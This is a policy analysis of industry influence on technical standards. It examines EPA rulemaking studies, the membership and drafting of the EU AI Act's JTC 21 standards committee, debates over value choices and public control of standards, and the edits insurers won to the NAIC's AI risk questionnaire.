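The court cases are stronger evidence because they do not depend on how students classified edits. Judges compared the finished rules with what Congress had required. Six of the 90 rules led to a final judgment, and environmental groups won in five of them. Among other things, EPA had repeatedly declined to limit toxic pollutants that most plants had not yet found ways to control. But six rules is a small sample, and environmental groups probably sued over the ones they thought they could beat.

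Public interest groups may have accidentally increased EPA's dependence on industry. EPA issued 73% of the rules under court-ordered deadlines, which Wagner and colleagues believe came mostly from environmental groups' lawsuits. They suggest that an agency in a hurry may rely more on the companies that already have the data. CEN and CENELEC, which shortened their procedure for AI standards after missing two deadlines, could face the same problem.

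### Who prevails in international standards

A study of the private committees that write international standards offers a closer comparison with JTC 21 than studies of US agencies, which write their own rules. In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers and technical experts at companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The companies made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. About 32% of those approached replied, giving 1,385 responses.

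When asked why they had succeeded in changing a draft ISO or IEC standard, 79% of European and 73% of US companies rated involvement, especially early involvement, as important or very important. This is partly because committees settle a standard's scope before its details, and do not reopen a settled stage unless members reject the draft outright. A company that first hears of a standard at the public enquiry can still object to a number in the draft, but it has probably missed the discussion of what to measure.

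By the public enquiry, 83% of European companies typically knew about a forthcoming standard, compared with fewer than 70% of US companies. Büthe and Mattli attribute the gap to national institutions. A European country usually has one main standards body, which passes on news and settles a single national position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, which treat such news as something to sell to their members. In a 2011 Regulatory Review summary of their book on private regulation, Büthe and Mattli report the opposite pattern in accounting standards, where US institutions are better organised and US interests tend to prevail.

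This complicates the capture argument, because the winners were not simply the richest companies or those from the most powerful country. After controlling for other factors, including whether a company's employees had already served on a standards committee, Büthe and Mattli found that its size had no effect on how often it took part. But large companies can more easily afford to send people to committees, so controlling for past service may hide part of the advantage of size. The result does not show that small companies take part as often as large ones.

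The survey also compared companies with one another, not with consumers or workers. Early and well-organised participants believe they get more of what they want. This supports the link between presence and control of the text, but we cannot tell from a European steelmaker's victory over an American one whether the public lost.

ISO and IEC's definition of consensus may matter more for people outside industry. Consensus means the absence of sustained opposition, and committees can overrule an objection made without a technical reason. A company with a laboratory can nearly always supply one, but a patients' group may not be able to, even if it is right that an error rate is intolerable.

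### Why influence is hard to measure

A company's lobbying success may reflect which issues it chooses to lobby on. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord makes this point in the conclusion to his research on public pressure. He finds that pressure campaigns by private interest groups are associated with lobbying success more often than other campaigns are. But his theory also predicts that these groups launch campaigns mainly when they expect them to help. A company that comments only on clauses the drafters already want to soften will usually get the changes it asks for without having influenced the drafters.

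Comment counts can also understate industry's influence. Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* shows that public interest organisations mobilise most public comments on US rules and concentrate their campaigns on a small share of policies. Thousands of copies of one letter can make the public look dominant on a rule even when a single company's 40-page technical comment changed the text.

The earliest influence may leave no trace in the drafts. Suppose regulators plan to require that hiring software select women at no less than 90% of the rate for men. A vendor persuades them over the phone to use 80%, and they publish a draft with that figure. If nobody objects, the final text is identical to the draft, and a researcher who compares the two will find no influence. EPA's records only reduce this problem, because they contain no version of the rules from before industry's first contact.

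Both sides can also exaggerate what they want. If the draft says 90%, a vendor that would be content with 80% may ask for 70%. When the drafters settle on 80%, the vendor appears to have won half of its request but has got everything it wanted. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen* describes the suspicion that agencies "over-propose" so that they can look responsive later. Regulators who want 80% may publish 90%, planning to come down to 80% when industry objects.

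Wagner and colleagues doubt that EPA could protect the public in this way. Judges consider each objection separately, not whether the agency compromised with industry overall, and EPA could not know in advance how many objections would come. But agencies may have other reasons to welcome pressure. Potter (2013), in *Responsive or Preemptive Bureaucracy*, proposes that they use interest groups' comments to win concessions from Congress and the president. In that case, a rule may move towards industry's position because the agency preferred that position from the start.

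A comment may also succeed because it is right. In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin (2023) ask why regulators, who do not face re-election, would give way to commenters. Comments may contain useful information, or regulators may fear losing in court, where gaps in their technical reasoning can count against them. It is hard for outsiders to tell which reason applies. Deleting a test that gives a different result each time it runs weakens a rule on paper but does the public little harm, whereas deleting a sound test because it is expensive may do a great deal. Researchers will overstate the harm if they count both deletions as "weakening", and will miss it if they assume that every accepted comment had merit.

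### What a convincing study would need

A better study would begin before companies have spoken to the drafters. Researchers could ask each drafter to write down the metric, data, threshold, tester and consequence they would choose. The researchers would then need every later draft and a record of every contact, including the employer and any paying client of the person involved. They could then see whether the drafters changed their minds after hearing from a company and whether anyone else had made the same request.

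Researchers would also need to judge the requests on their merits. Independent engineers could do this without knowing who had made each request or whether it had succeeded. If drafters accepted weak arguments from companies more often than equally weak arguments from others, the quality of the arguments could not explain the difference. A stronger test would be to remove the names from a random half of the comments, which would show whether drafters respond to the company or to what it says. Removing names would not, however, offset the advantage of a company that can pay for better comments.

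Researchers could check whether the changes weakened the standard by running the earlier and later versions of a test on systems with known faults. If the first version catches eight out of ten faulty systems and the final one catches five, the change weakened the test, whatever reasons the drafters gave. Supporting a claim of capture would require finding the same pattern across many decisions, preferably compared with similar standards that companies had less chance to shape.

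Outsiders could not do such a study of the European AI standards today, because JTC 21 keeps its working drafts confidential, as well as the identities of the people who propose changes.

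## The case against leaving value choices to standards bodies

Some critics think a private committee should not settle certain questions, however fair its members are. They argue that standards for algorithmic systems determine how much bias or risk people must put up with, and that public bodies should make such choices because standards bodies lack the public authority to do so. These critics would object even if researchers showed that companies had never weakened a clause of the AI Act's standards.

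If the argument is sound, a better balance of interests on JTC 21 would not be enough. A committee with equal numbers of company engineers, trade unionists, consumer advocates and academics could agree to allow hiring software to miss qualified women up to ten percentage points more often than qualified men. That limit might be sensible, but rejected applicants could neither elect nor vote out the people who chose it.

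### The choices inside a standard

Legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) made an early version of this case in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a few months after the Commission proposed the Act. They called CEN and CENELEC arguably the most important actors in the proposal, although its text mentioned neither. They expected standardisation to be "where the real rule-making" would occur, because following a standard is cheaper and safer for providers. They added that even ordinary safety standards involve value choices, such as how much risk to accept when the evidence is uncertain.

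*Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, a separate note by Veale, identifies such choices article by article in the draft. For example, providers must examine their assumptions about what their data measure. School grades do not always reflect achievement, and crime records cover only observed crimes. A standard has to specify, or leave open, how much evidence an assumption needs. It may also have to specify how uncertain a system's output must be before the system warns its user, and whether laboratory tests are enough or the provider must test the system in real conditions.

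Not everyone accepts that standards contain value choices. *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* (2023), from the US technology think tank ITIF, dismisses as "malarky" the idea that European standards can promote European values. That view is reasonable for many standards but much harder to defend for others.

### A log file and an error gap

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, which are automatic records of events during operation. A standard could specify file and date formats so that an inspector can open any vendor's logs with the same program. Vendors may argue over the formats, since each would like to keep its own. But engineers can settle this among themselves, because a job applicant has no stake in which format is chosen as long as the inspector can read the file.

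For biometric identification, the draft Act listed the minimum contents of the log, including the input data that led to a match and the identities of the people who checked it. For other systems, it asked only for a level of traceability "appropriate" to their purpose. If the standard log format for hiring software has no field for a recruiter's reasons for overriding the software, nobody can use the logs to check whether recruiters give worse reasons for rejecting women. Adding the field would help, but longer logs also hold more personal information, and Veale worries that the logging duty could provide a legal basis for collecting huge amounts of data. A committee that sets the log format may therefore be trading privacy against the ability to detect discrimination, even if it sees the format as a purely technical matter.

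How large a gap in error rates to tolerate between groups is a value choice, although engineers have a lot to contribute. In the earlier hiring example, the software's miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for qualified women than for qualified men. With 300 qualified people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about seven points either way. To enforce a two-point limit, a committee would need test data on several thousand qualified people in each group. Engineers can also estimate how many more unqualified candidates an employer would have to interview if the vendor reduced the gap.

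None of this shows whether a gap of five points is acceptable, which depends on how to weigh an employer's time against a qualified woman's lost chance of a job. In *European standardization in flux* (2026), a study of how the EU tries to control AI standards, Hennessy and Mügge treat how much remaining bias is acceptable as an ethical question beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies.

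One way to distinguish the two is to call a choice technical if measurement would settle a disagreement about it, and a value choice if people could accept every measurement and still disagree about who should bear the burden. By this test, standards often contain both kinds of choice, sometimes in a single clause. Setting the size of a test sample, for example, involves a value choice even though it looks technical, because a small sample lets a greater number of biased systems pass, while a large one costs vendors more.

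Veale points out that a committee still makes a value choice if it leaves the number out of a standard and lets providers decide how large a gap to tolerate, because a provider that follows the standard gains the presumption of conformity even for a gap it picked itself.

### Why public authority matters

The people harmed by an algorithm's errors are often not its customers. An employer that dislikes its hiring software can buy another product, but applicants cannot choose which software screens them. They depend on the law for protection, and in a democracy they have some say in the law through elections.

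Elected representatives and the people AI systems affect have little say in standards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the European Parliament has no binding veto over a harmonised standard. Most of the communities that AI systems affect have no experience of standardisation, and they may have no EU-level organisation to represent them. *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, a paper from the digital rights network EDRi, concluded that the EU's AI Act should not delegate any decision that may affect key political or legal points.

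Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also saw a constitutional risk. Under the *Meroni* doctrine, which dates from two judgments of 1958, EU institutions may not delegate wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. The EU's product rules avoid this problem only as long as standards count as private technical documents. As courts treat standards more like law, the arrangement looks more like an unlawful transfer of the Commission's power. The Court of Justice has since moved further towards treating them as law in *Public.Resource.Org*. But it did not declare the delegation unlawful in that case or in *James Elliott*, so this part of the argument is still a prediction.

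Critics sometimes confuse a standards body's lack of authority with its lack of expertise. According to Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, the Commission responded to the lack of expertise in January 2025, when it told CEN and CENELEC in an updated draft of its request to gather expertise in fundamental rights. Human rights lawyers could tell a committee what the courts have said about discrimination, but where the courts have not set a limit, a lawyer has no more right than an engineer to choose one.

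Davis and Schmidt also report a dilemma that other commentators have raised. A standards body can answer the contested questions itself, even though it lacks the legitimacy to do so, or it can wait for consensus among interests that may never agree.

### What the drafters think

Some of the people who write the standards share these doubts. For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) and Hélène Herman, a doctoral student in sociology, interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts between April and October 2024. They included academics, consumer representatives, public officials and employees of small firms and large technology companies. Six had a background in computer science and five in running standards projects. The other five came from fields such as law and philosophy or represented interest groups. Gornet kept the interviewees anonymous and chose them to cover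 the range of participants, so the interviews show which opinions exist on the committee but not how common they are.

One expert said that people in information technology believe "ethics cannot be standardised", and expected the committee to produce only a fairly general framework. Another recalled colleagues objecting that standards "cannot decide what is good or wrong", but thought they had misunderstood the proposal. A third said that standards on ethics are meant to create conditions in which people can make ethical decisions. Similarly, a consumer representative said that only democratically adopted laws should define fundamental rights, but that a standard can describe the conditions under which the use of AI respects them.

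The drafters were also unsure how much the law allowed them to decide. "We don't know how far we are allowed to hold the pen," said the head of a small company. The same person described the requirements in JTC 21's planned main standard as useful for putting the law into practice, but not precise enough to determine how high a threshold should be.

Gornet concludes that standards bodies avoid hard value choices by keeping their texts general, so the standards repeat the ethical principles they were supposed to make precise. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC also have rules telling drafters not to address legal compliance in the standards themselves. Partly for that reason, rights and ethics end up in technical reports that impose no requirements.

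The drafters stay within the limits of their authority, but no public body makes the value choice in their place, so the vendor makes it. Gornet prefers standards for particular uses of AI, which could set specific requirements and so produce clearer tests. But a committee that writes a precise rule for hiring software has to make more value choices than one that writes a vague rule for all uses of AI.

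### Proposals for public control

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs the consultancy Beyond Reach, propose a "twin track" for setting standards in a 2025 report, which the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises. CEN, CENELEC and their telecommunications counterpart, ETSI, would keep standards that mainly make products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety. The European Commission would handle the rest through common specifications, which it would draft in a more open process. This second track would cover products that affect many groups in different settings, especially where those groups' interests conflict with the provider's or where protecting them causes significant political debate.

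Article 41 of the EU AI Act already lets the Commission adopt common specifications as a fallback if harmonised standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". Yeung and Shaw would make them the normal route for contested subjects. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) suggests using common specifications to fill gaps that standards leave on safety and rights, and proposes a public benchmarking institute. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants an earlier safeguard, with the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board checking that proposed product laws do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies.

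Yeung and Shaw's first track is hard to reconcile with the view that safety thresholds also contain value choices. They could reply that people mostly agree about minimum safety, and that political disagreement matters more than the presence of values. But a choice causes disagreement only if people hear about it. A decision to tolerate an error gap in a confidential draft may cause no debate, and would then stay with the committee. The proposal also assigns whole standards to one track or the other, although a standard for logs may contain both a harmless file format and a serious decision about privacy. Yeung and Shaw themselves call for more work on the criteria and procedures.

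It may be better to divide the questions within each document between public bodies and standards committees than to assign whole documents to one or the other. For hiring software, a public body could decide how large a gap in error rates to tolerate, and a standards committee could specify how to measure it. US policy on private standards already reserves decisions about acceptable risk for federal agencies.

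### Replies from defenders of the system

Before 1985, European legislators tried to write technical details into product law one product at a time, and could not keep up. Since then, they have set "essential requirements" and left the details to standards bodies. *Policy strategies for value-based technology standards* gives steel pipes and electrical plugs among its examples. Standards for plugs also determine how much risk people must bear, so critics need to explain why bias is different.

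Critics have a fairly good explanation for treating bias differently from plug safety. People disagree about what counts as unfair treatment by hiring software, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, whereas everyone agrees that an electric shock is an injury and the victim knows it happened. Plugs are also a settled technology, while *Policy strategies for value-based technology standards* finds that the European approach struggles when companies develop and standardise a product at the same time. These differences of degree make the case for public control stronger for bias than for plugs, but they do not show that standards bodies should set plug standards without any public control.

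Defenders also say that legislators already made the political choices when they set the essential requirements. Legislators did make some of these choices in the AI Act by banning certain practices and deciding which uses count as high-risk. But they used words like "appropriate" and "acceptable" rather than specifying how much bias to tolerate. They may have had political reasons for this, as Hennessy and Mügge note that policymakers may like the way standards bodies resolve sensitive issues out of public view. If so, returning the question to legislators would not guarantee an answer.

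Public authorities also act before and after the drafting. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, stresses that the Commission consults stakeholders on each request and that member states approve it. The Commission can also refuse to cite the finished standard. Two JTC 21 participants told Hennessy and Mügge that officials also speak up during the drafting when a text conflicts with the Act, although this is hard to verify because the meetings are confidential. But one of Gornet's interviewees said officials hold back because "they don't want people to say that it is the European Commission's standard". The Commission can block a bad limit by refusing to cite a standard, but it cannot choose a better one this way, and every refusal makes providers wait longer for a standard.

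The reply about information is more troubling for the critics. Several of Gornet's interviewees doubted that the Commission had the expertise to write common specifications, and expected it to turn to the same JTC 21 experts. One saw this as an advantage because the Commission could pick people it trusted. Another warned that the consensus procedure would disappear. Drafting by a public body may do little to reduce companies' influence, as the US Environmental Protection Agency's early contacts with industry over its air pollution rules suggest. Gornet also reports the objection that the Commission is an executive body, not a parliament, and that it too might work on common specifications behind closed doors.

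The argument from authority requires only that someone answerable to the public make the final choice and defend it, even if companies know more than officials. If the Commission followed industry's advice and set a limit of five points, members of the European Parliament could ask why it was not three, and national governments would have had to approve it. This is weaker accountability than a vote in Parliament, but stronger than applicants can expect when a committee or a vendor chooses the limit.

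Industry's main objection to common specifications is that they would cut Europe off from the rest of the world. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, warns that they could depart from international standards, fragment markets and create barriers to trade. The risk is real if the Commission writes its own version of everything, but it would be much smaller if the Commission set only the limits and left measurement methods to international standards. A vendor could then run the same test everywhere and compare the result with each market's limit.

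## Who takes part: membership and comment counts

Critics and defenders of industry participation both cite the number of people involved. For JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act's standards, published counts differ on whether industry has a majority. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies and consultancies supplied most of the participants it could identify. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in 2026 that most of the committee's experts come from other backgrounds. Both could be right, because the majority may depend on whether consultants count as industry.

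### Three statements about one committee

| Source | Date of the data | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | Late 2024 | 143 people who appeared online as participants | 54 from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from academia and think tanks, 13 from civil society |
| European Commission | January 2025 | More than 200 registered experts | Industry is "the majority"; no figures |
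| JTC 21 questionnaire, cited by the European Commission | Spring 2025 | 146 people who replied, out of 195 | Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together exceed half |

Corporate Europe Observatory built its list mainly by searching LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21". It added people whom others had described in posts as participants, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles. Companies employed 38% of the 143 people, so they are a majority (55%) only when counted with the consultancies. The four types in the table cover 114 people, and the other 29 may include public officials and staff of standards bodies.

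The Commission's statement of January 2025 is harder to check. Commission officials could see the register of experts but not who employs them, and the Commission said it had no official figures yet. Officials attend the meetings and would know many of the participants, so the statement was probably an informed impression.

JTC 21's inclusiveness group, chaired by a representative of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), launched the questionnaire on 14 March 2025. It asked participants about their nationality, gender and the interest they represent. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), 75% of the eligible members and observers replied, but they may not be representative of the rest.

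### Why the counts differ

How consultants were classified could explain the whole difference. Corporate Europe Observatory counted all 24 of them as industry, which brought industry's share to 78 of 143 people. If the questionnaire had reached the same people and seven of those consultants had called themselves independent, industry's share would have been 71 of 143, just under half. The Commission does not explain who the "independents" are, and a freelance consultant might honestly choose that label while earning most of their income from software companies.

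Small firms raise a similar problem. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists Small Business Standards, which represents businesses, among the civil society organisations at a plenary meeting in November 2025. If questionnaire respondents used the same classification, some of the people counted as "civil society" represent companies. This probably affects only a few people, but "more than half" could mean 51%, so a few could make a difference.

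The 49 people who did not reply could also change the result. If 74 of the 146 respondents came from outside industry, the smallest possible majority, then 72 came from industry. Industry would still have a majority of all 195 people if it employed 26 of the 49 who did not reply. If 60% of respondents came from outside industry, it would need 40 of the 49. People from civil society may have been keener to answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness, but no published evidence shows this. ETUC (2025) planned to compare the answers with attendance records from plenary meetings, which could help to show who did not reply.

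The LinkedIn method is probably biased too, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, while a civil servant gains little from doing so. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume that some kinds of participant report their membership more often than others. Several of its sources thought the list looked accurate, but they may have recognised the names on it without noticing which ones were missing.

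Timing probably explains less. About three months separate Corporate Europe Observatory's count from the launch of the questionnaire. Fourteen new members from outside industry would have ended the industry majority in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. That is possible, but it is a lot for one committee to add in one winter.

The most likely explanation is that the two counts treat consultants differently, which could reverse the result even if nobody miscounted. The Commission's figure is also compatible with Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that civil society made up 9% of participants, because the Commission counts civil society together with three other groups. These groups don't share a single interest opposed to industry's. A public official may want a standard that is cheap to enforce, for example, while an academic may want one that uses a favourite method. The Commission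 says that experts from civil society are "clearly more numerous" on JTC 21 than in work on other product safety laws, but it gives no figures for the comparison. Even if it is right, consumer and worker groups could still be a small minority of the committee.

### What remains unpublished

CEN-CENELEC keeps the full questionnaire results on its internal platform, while JTC 21's public website has a summary. The register does not list the consultants' clients. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations.

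In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman described the lack of public access to JTC 21's composition, agendas and minutes as a significant issue. The Ombudsman asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission has the legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

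CEN-CENELEC could resolve much of the dispute, without naming anyone, by publishing the number of registered experts for each type of employer, with separate rows for consultants and for organisations that represent small firms. It could also publish how many people in each row answered the questionnaire.

### Members, drafters and voters

National mirror committees settle how each country votes on a European standard, so their membership matters at least as much as that of JTC 21. Few national bodies publish it. Corporate Europe Observatory analysed three lists:

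| Country | Listed members | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Not given here | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not given here | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the list |

These figures are more reliable than the LinkedIn count because they are based on official lists, although Corporate Europe Observatory had to decide who belonged in each category. They come from only three of the 34 countries in CEN and CENELEC, and committees that publish their membership may differ from those that do not. Still, all three have an industry majority, and none has more than a handful of people from civil society.

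Consumer groups have tried to narrow this gap. In February 2025 ANEC set up an AI task force to prepare people for work on the mirror committees. ETUC reported that the task force had nine members from eight countries, or about one per country. One of those countries is the Netherlands, where industry has 30 people.

Membership lists are weak evidence of who writes a standard. All four interest groups that EU law recognises in standardisation have representatives following JTC 21, but their involvement varies. According to the Commission, ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS, the environmental coalition, apparently monitors the work without taking an active part in technical discussions. A head count would give an ANEC expert who debates each clause the same weight as an ECOS observer who only follows the work.

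Plenary attendance is also a poor guide to how many people draft standards. More than 160 people took part in the Stavanger plenary in May 2025, and around 200 registered for the one in Copenhagen that November, but national delegations meet at plenaries to discuss strategy, not to draft. One national committee officer estimated that at most five people do the writing, though this evidence is anecdotal.

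The group of writers became smaller still in October 2025. To speed up the work, CEN-CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small drafting group finish six of the most delayed drafts, and to choose its members from "already-active experts". The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. According to ETUC, some experts objected, and the committee's chair prepared a plan that took their concerns into account. The LinkedIn search and the questionnaire came too early to cover this group. Choosing people who are already active saves time, but it favours organisations that could afford to take part from the start.

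CEN and CENELEC (2026) give recognised interest groups the same rights as other experts in working groups and observer status in the committees above them. Unlike ordinary experts, these groups may also submit a formal opinion on a draft, and all voters can see that opinion while the ballot is open. When the national bodies voted on whether to adopt the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, ETUC recorded 21 in favour, none against and five abstentions. That tally does not show which interests prevailed inside the 26 mirror committees.

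Membership counts for JTC 21 also leave out the people who write the international standards it adopts. Eight of the eleven documents the committee had published by May 2025 came from ISO and IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory found no recent membership figures for those bodies, but it cites a 2004 study of ISO standards in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. People active at both the European and international levels told the Observatory that the international AI committee is now much less diverse than JTC 21 and consists almost entirely of large technology companies.

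### Who comments in the United States

Commenters are easier to identify at the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. The NAIC's *AI System Evaluation Tools* (2025), which summarises feedback on the first draft of its AI questionnaire, names 17 parties and says the list may be incomplete. It omits at least one organisation, the American Academy of Actuaries (2025), which sent a letter that September.

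The count below includes each organisation once, however many letters it sent, and would include each signatory of a joint letter separately. A trade association counts once, whatever its size. The consumer representatives count once because the NAIC lists them as a single party. "ITC", which appears once in the summary, is probably a misprint for AITC, so the two count as one.

| Type of organisation | Commenters on the first draft | Number |
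|---|---|---|
| Insurance trade associations | ACLI, AHIP, AITC, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NALC, NAMIC, RAA | 10 |
| State regulators | Connecticut, Missouri, Pennsylvania, Texas | 4 |
| Software vendors and consultancies | Monitaur, RRC | 2 |
| Consumer representatives | Listed as one party | 1 |
| Professional bodies | American Academy of Actuaries | 1 |

The trade associations represent life insurers and sellers of annuities (ACLI, CAI, IRI and NALC), health insurers (AHIP and BCBSA), property and casualty insurers (APCIA and NAMIC), reinsurers (RAA) and insurance technology companies (AITC). They make up ten of the 18 commenters. Four of the others are state regulators, who were commenting on their colleagues' work. Without the regulators, the associations make up ten of 14.

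The summary names no individual insurer, but the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) represents 275 member companies, which hold 93% of the industry's assets. Counting companies instead of organisations would therefore make industry's share far larger. The consumer entry also represents several people, but they have far fewer resources.

The trade associations also commented on a wider range of topics. The NAIC sorted the feedback into ten topics, and at least one trade association commented on each. The consumer representatives are listed under four: confidentiality, consumer complaints, the assessment of risk, and whether AI is riskier than other methods. Six trade associations and the state of Missouri commented on the burden of answering the questionnaire. The consumer representatives did not, so a regulator reading the letters on that topic would not have heard from them how useful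 the answers might be.

The number of commenters on the second draft depends heavily on whether a joint letter is counted once or once for each organisation that sent it. On 5 December 2025, ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC, and RAA (2025) sent the NAIC a joint letter about its plans to try out the questionnaire. All eight had commented on the first draft.

ACLI had sent its own letter three days earlier. Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle (2025), two policy staff and the association's chief life actuary, enclosed a marked-up copy of the questionnaire with more than two dozen margin notes. ACLI still counts as one organisation, as would a consumer advocate who sent a single page. Gyger and colleagues also complained that the fast timetable had reduced the opportunity for careful review. Volunteers probably found the deadline harder to meet than an association with its own actuaries did.

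NIST reported about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations on drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework, so some organisations must have commented more than once. These totals do not show how many of the organisations were companies or how much each one wrote.

### What a head count can show

Head counts are better evidence that a group is absent than that a group dominates. The British mirror committee has two civil society members out of 89, so it can hear directly from very few consumer or rights groups, whatever the other members think. An industry majority is harder to interpret, because companies often disagree.

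Hours worked would be a better measure of industry's share of the work than the number of participants. If 97 of JTC 21's 195 participants came from industry and spent 20 hours a month on the standards, while the other 98 spent five, industry would supply about 80% of the hours on a committee that was evenly balanced by headcount. ETUC reports that the questionnaire asked about time commitments, so CEN-CENELEC may already have the data to check this. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman mentions only the number of people.

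Comment totals are similarly limited because they don't show how much each comment matters to its sender. A company might send 200 comments about wording and one about a threshold, but care only about the threshold. The working group's draft on risk management drew more than 1,300 comments in 2025, and its draft on quality management more than 1,100, but ETUC reports these totals without saying who sent the comments.

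The membership of a working group does not predict how a vote will go. The group responsible for quality management agreed unanimously on its draft on 14 October 2025. The public enquiry then brought 1,288 comments, and when it closed in January 2026 the draft had not won enough support, either by the number of countries in favour or by their population.

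## What insurers' comments changed in the US regulators' AI questionnaire

Insurance trade associations were the largest group of commenters on the NAIC's AI questionnaire, and the NAIC kept a public record of what happened to many of their requests. On 7 December 2025, insurance regulators from 28 states edited the text on a screen in front of people who had asked for changes. NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), the minutes of that meeting, lists the proposer of most edits and often includes the regulators' reasons for accepting or refusing them.

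The regulators refused the industry's broadest requests that day and accepted many narrower ones. By August 2026, however, the text was closer to several requests they had refused or put off. It also had new questions that require more of insurers.

### The four exhibits

Version 5.0 of the questionnaire appeared in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), the papers for a meeting on 31 August 2026. The questionnaire has four parts, called exhibits.

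Exhibit A is a table with 13 rows for the parts of an insurer's business, from marketing to claims and reinsurance. In each row the insurer enters how many AI systems it uses, how many it added recently, and how many AI models directly affect consumers or materially affect its finances. A second part, new in this version, lets regulators request an inventory of the insurer's models.

Exhibit B covers governance, such as what the board does and how the insurer tests systems it buys from vendors. Regulators can request the answers as a narrative or a checklist. Exhibit C has 15 questions about each high-risk model, including its limitations, the date of its last test and any action regulators have taken over it. Exhibit D lists 25 types of data, such as income, job history and voice analysis. The insurer states which types its models use and where it gets the data.

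None of the exhibits sets a pass mark. Suppose an insurer replies that its fraud detector wrongly flags 6% of honest claims, and 9% of those from customers over 70. That reply answers the question, as would one giving figures of 2% and 20%. An examiner who thinks the gap is too large has to show that it breaks an existing law, such as the state's unfair trade practices law. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026) explains that the questionnaire is not a certification, a rating system or a new insurance law.

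Insurers' comments could therefore change what regulators learn and how much work insurers must do to answer the questionnaire, but not how well their systems have to perform.

### From first draft to supplement

| Date | Version | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | First draft | Open to comment |
| November 2025 | 2.0 | Sent out with regulators' responses to the comments |
| 7 December 2025 | Edits towards a third version | Discussed line by line in public |
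| March to September 2026 | Pilot | Tried out by 12 states |
| End of August 2026 | 5.0 | Planned 30-day comment period in September |
| October 2026 | 6.0 | Planned 14-day comment period |
| November 2026 | 7.0 | Planned vote on adoption in Dallas |

The pilot grew from 10 states to 12, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania. Some states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them separately. Because states could adapt the questions, insurers in different states did not necessarily test the same version.

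During 2026 the NAIC renamed the questionnaire the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. NAIC staff said that earlier comments had raised questions about when regulators would use it, so they added text stressing that it supplements the existing handbooks for examiners. Those handbooks, not the questionnaire, guide regulators in choosing which insurers to question. It is unclear whether the commissioners adopted the final version in Dallas.

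### Requests on 7 December

The working group had asked for proposed edits by 2 December, marked on the draft itself, and staff compiled them in a chart. At the meeting a regulator read out each edit, people argued about it, and the group settled it by general consent instead of a vote. The table shows the main requests:

| Request | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Remove references to reviews of insurance products and policy forms | Annuity insurers (CAI) | Accepted |
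| Allow approximate counts of AI models | Life insurers (ACLI) | Accepted |
| Make clear that Exhibit C relies on the insurer's own view of what is "high risk" | CAI | Accepted, but regulators may ask how the insurer assesses risk |
| Call for "appropriate risk-based" oversight instead of "adequate" oversight | CAI | Accepted |
| Make regulators accept answers an insurer gave in the past 12 months | ACLI | Altered: regulators "may" accept answers that are still current |
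| Delete the "Other" row in Exhibit A | Property and casualty insurers (APCIA) | Altered: the row became "Other (if applicable)" |
| Have regulators from other states defer to an insurer's lead state on financial risk | CAI | Altered: a general reference to the examiners' handbooks |
| Leave out algorithms that do not make decisions autonomously | ACLI | Refused |
| Limit Exhibit A to high-risk uses | APCIA | Refused |
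| Leave financial risk out | ACLI | Refused |
| Replace counts in Exhibit A with yes-or-no answers | Monitaur, a software vendor | Refused |
| Tell regulators to use only the exhibits relevant to their examination | Mutual insurers (NAMIC) | Refused as already covered |

The most important decision was to keep the questionnaire's coverage of systems that only influence human decisions. An insurer can nearly always point to an employee who makes the final decision. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August 2026 that the most consistent answer he gets to questions about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. Under ACLI's proposal, many insurers that give this answer could have left the systems out of their responses. Regulators from Iowa and Vermont replied that a system can influence a decision without making it.

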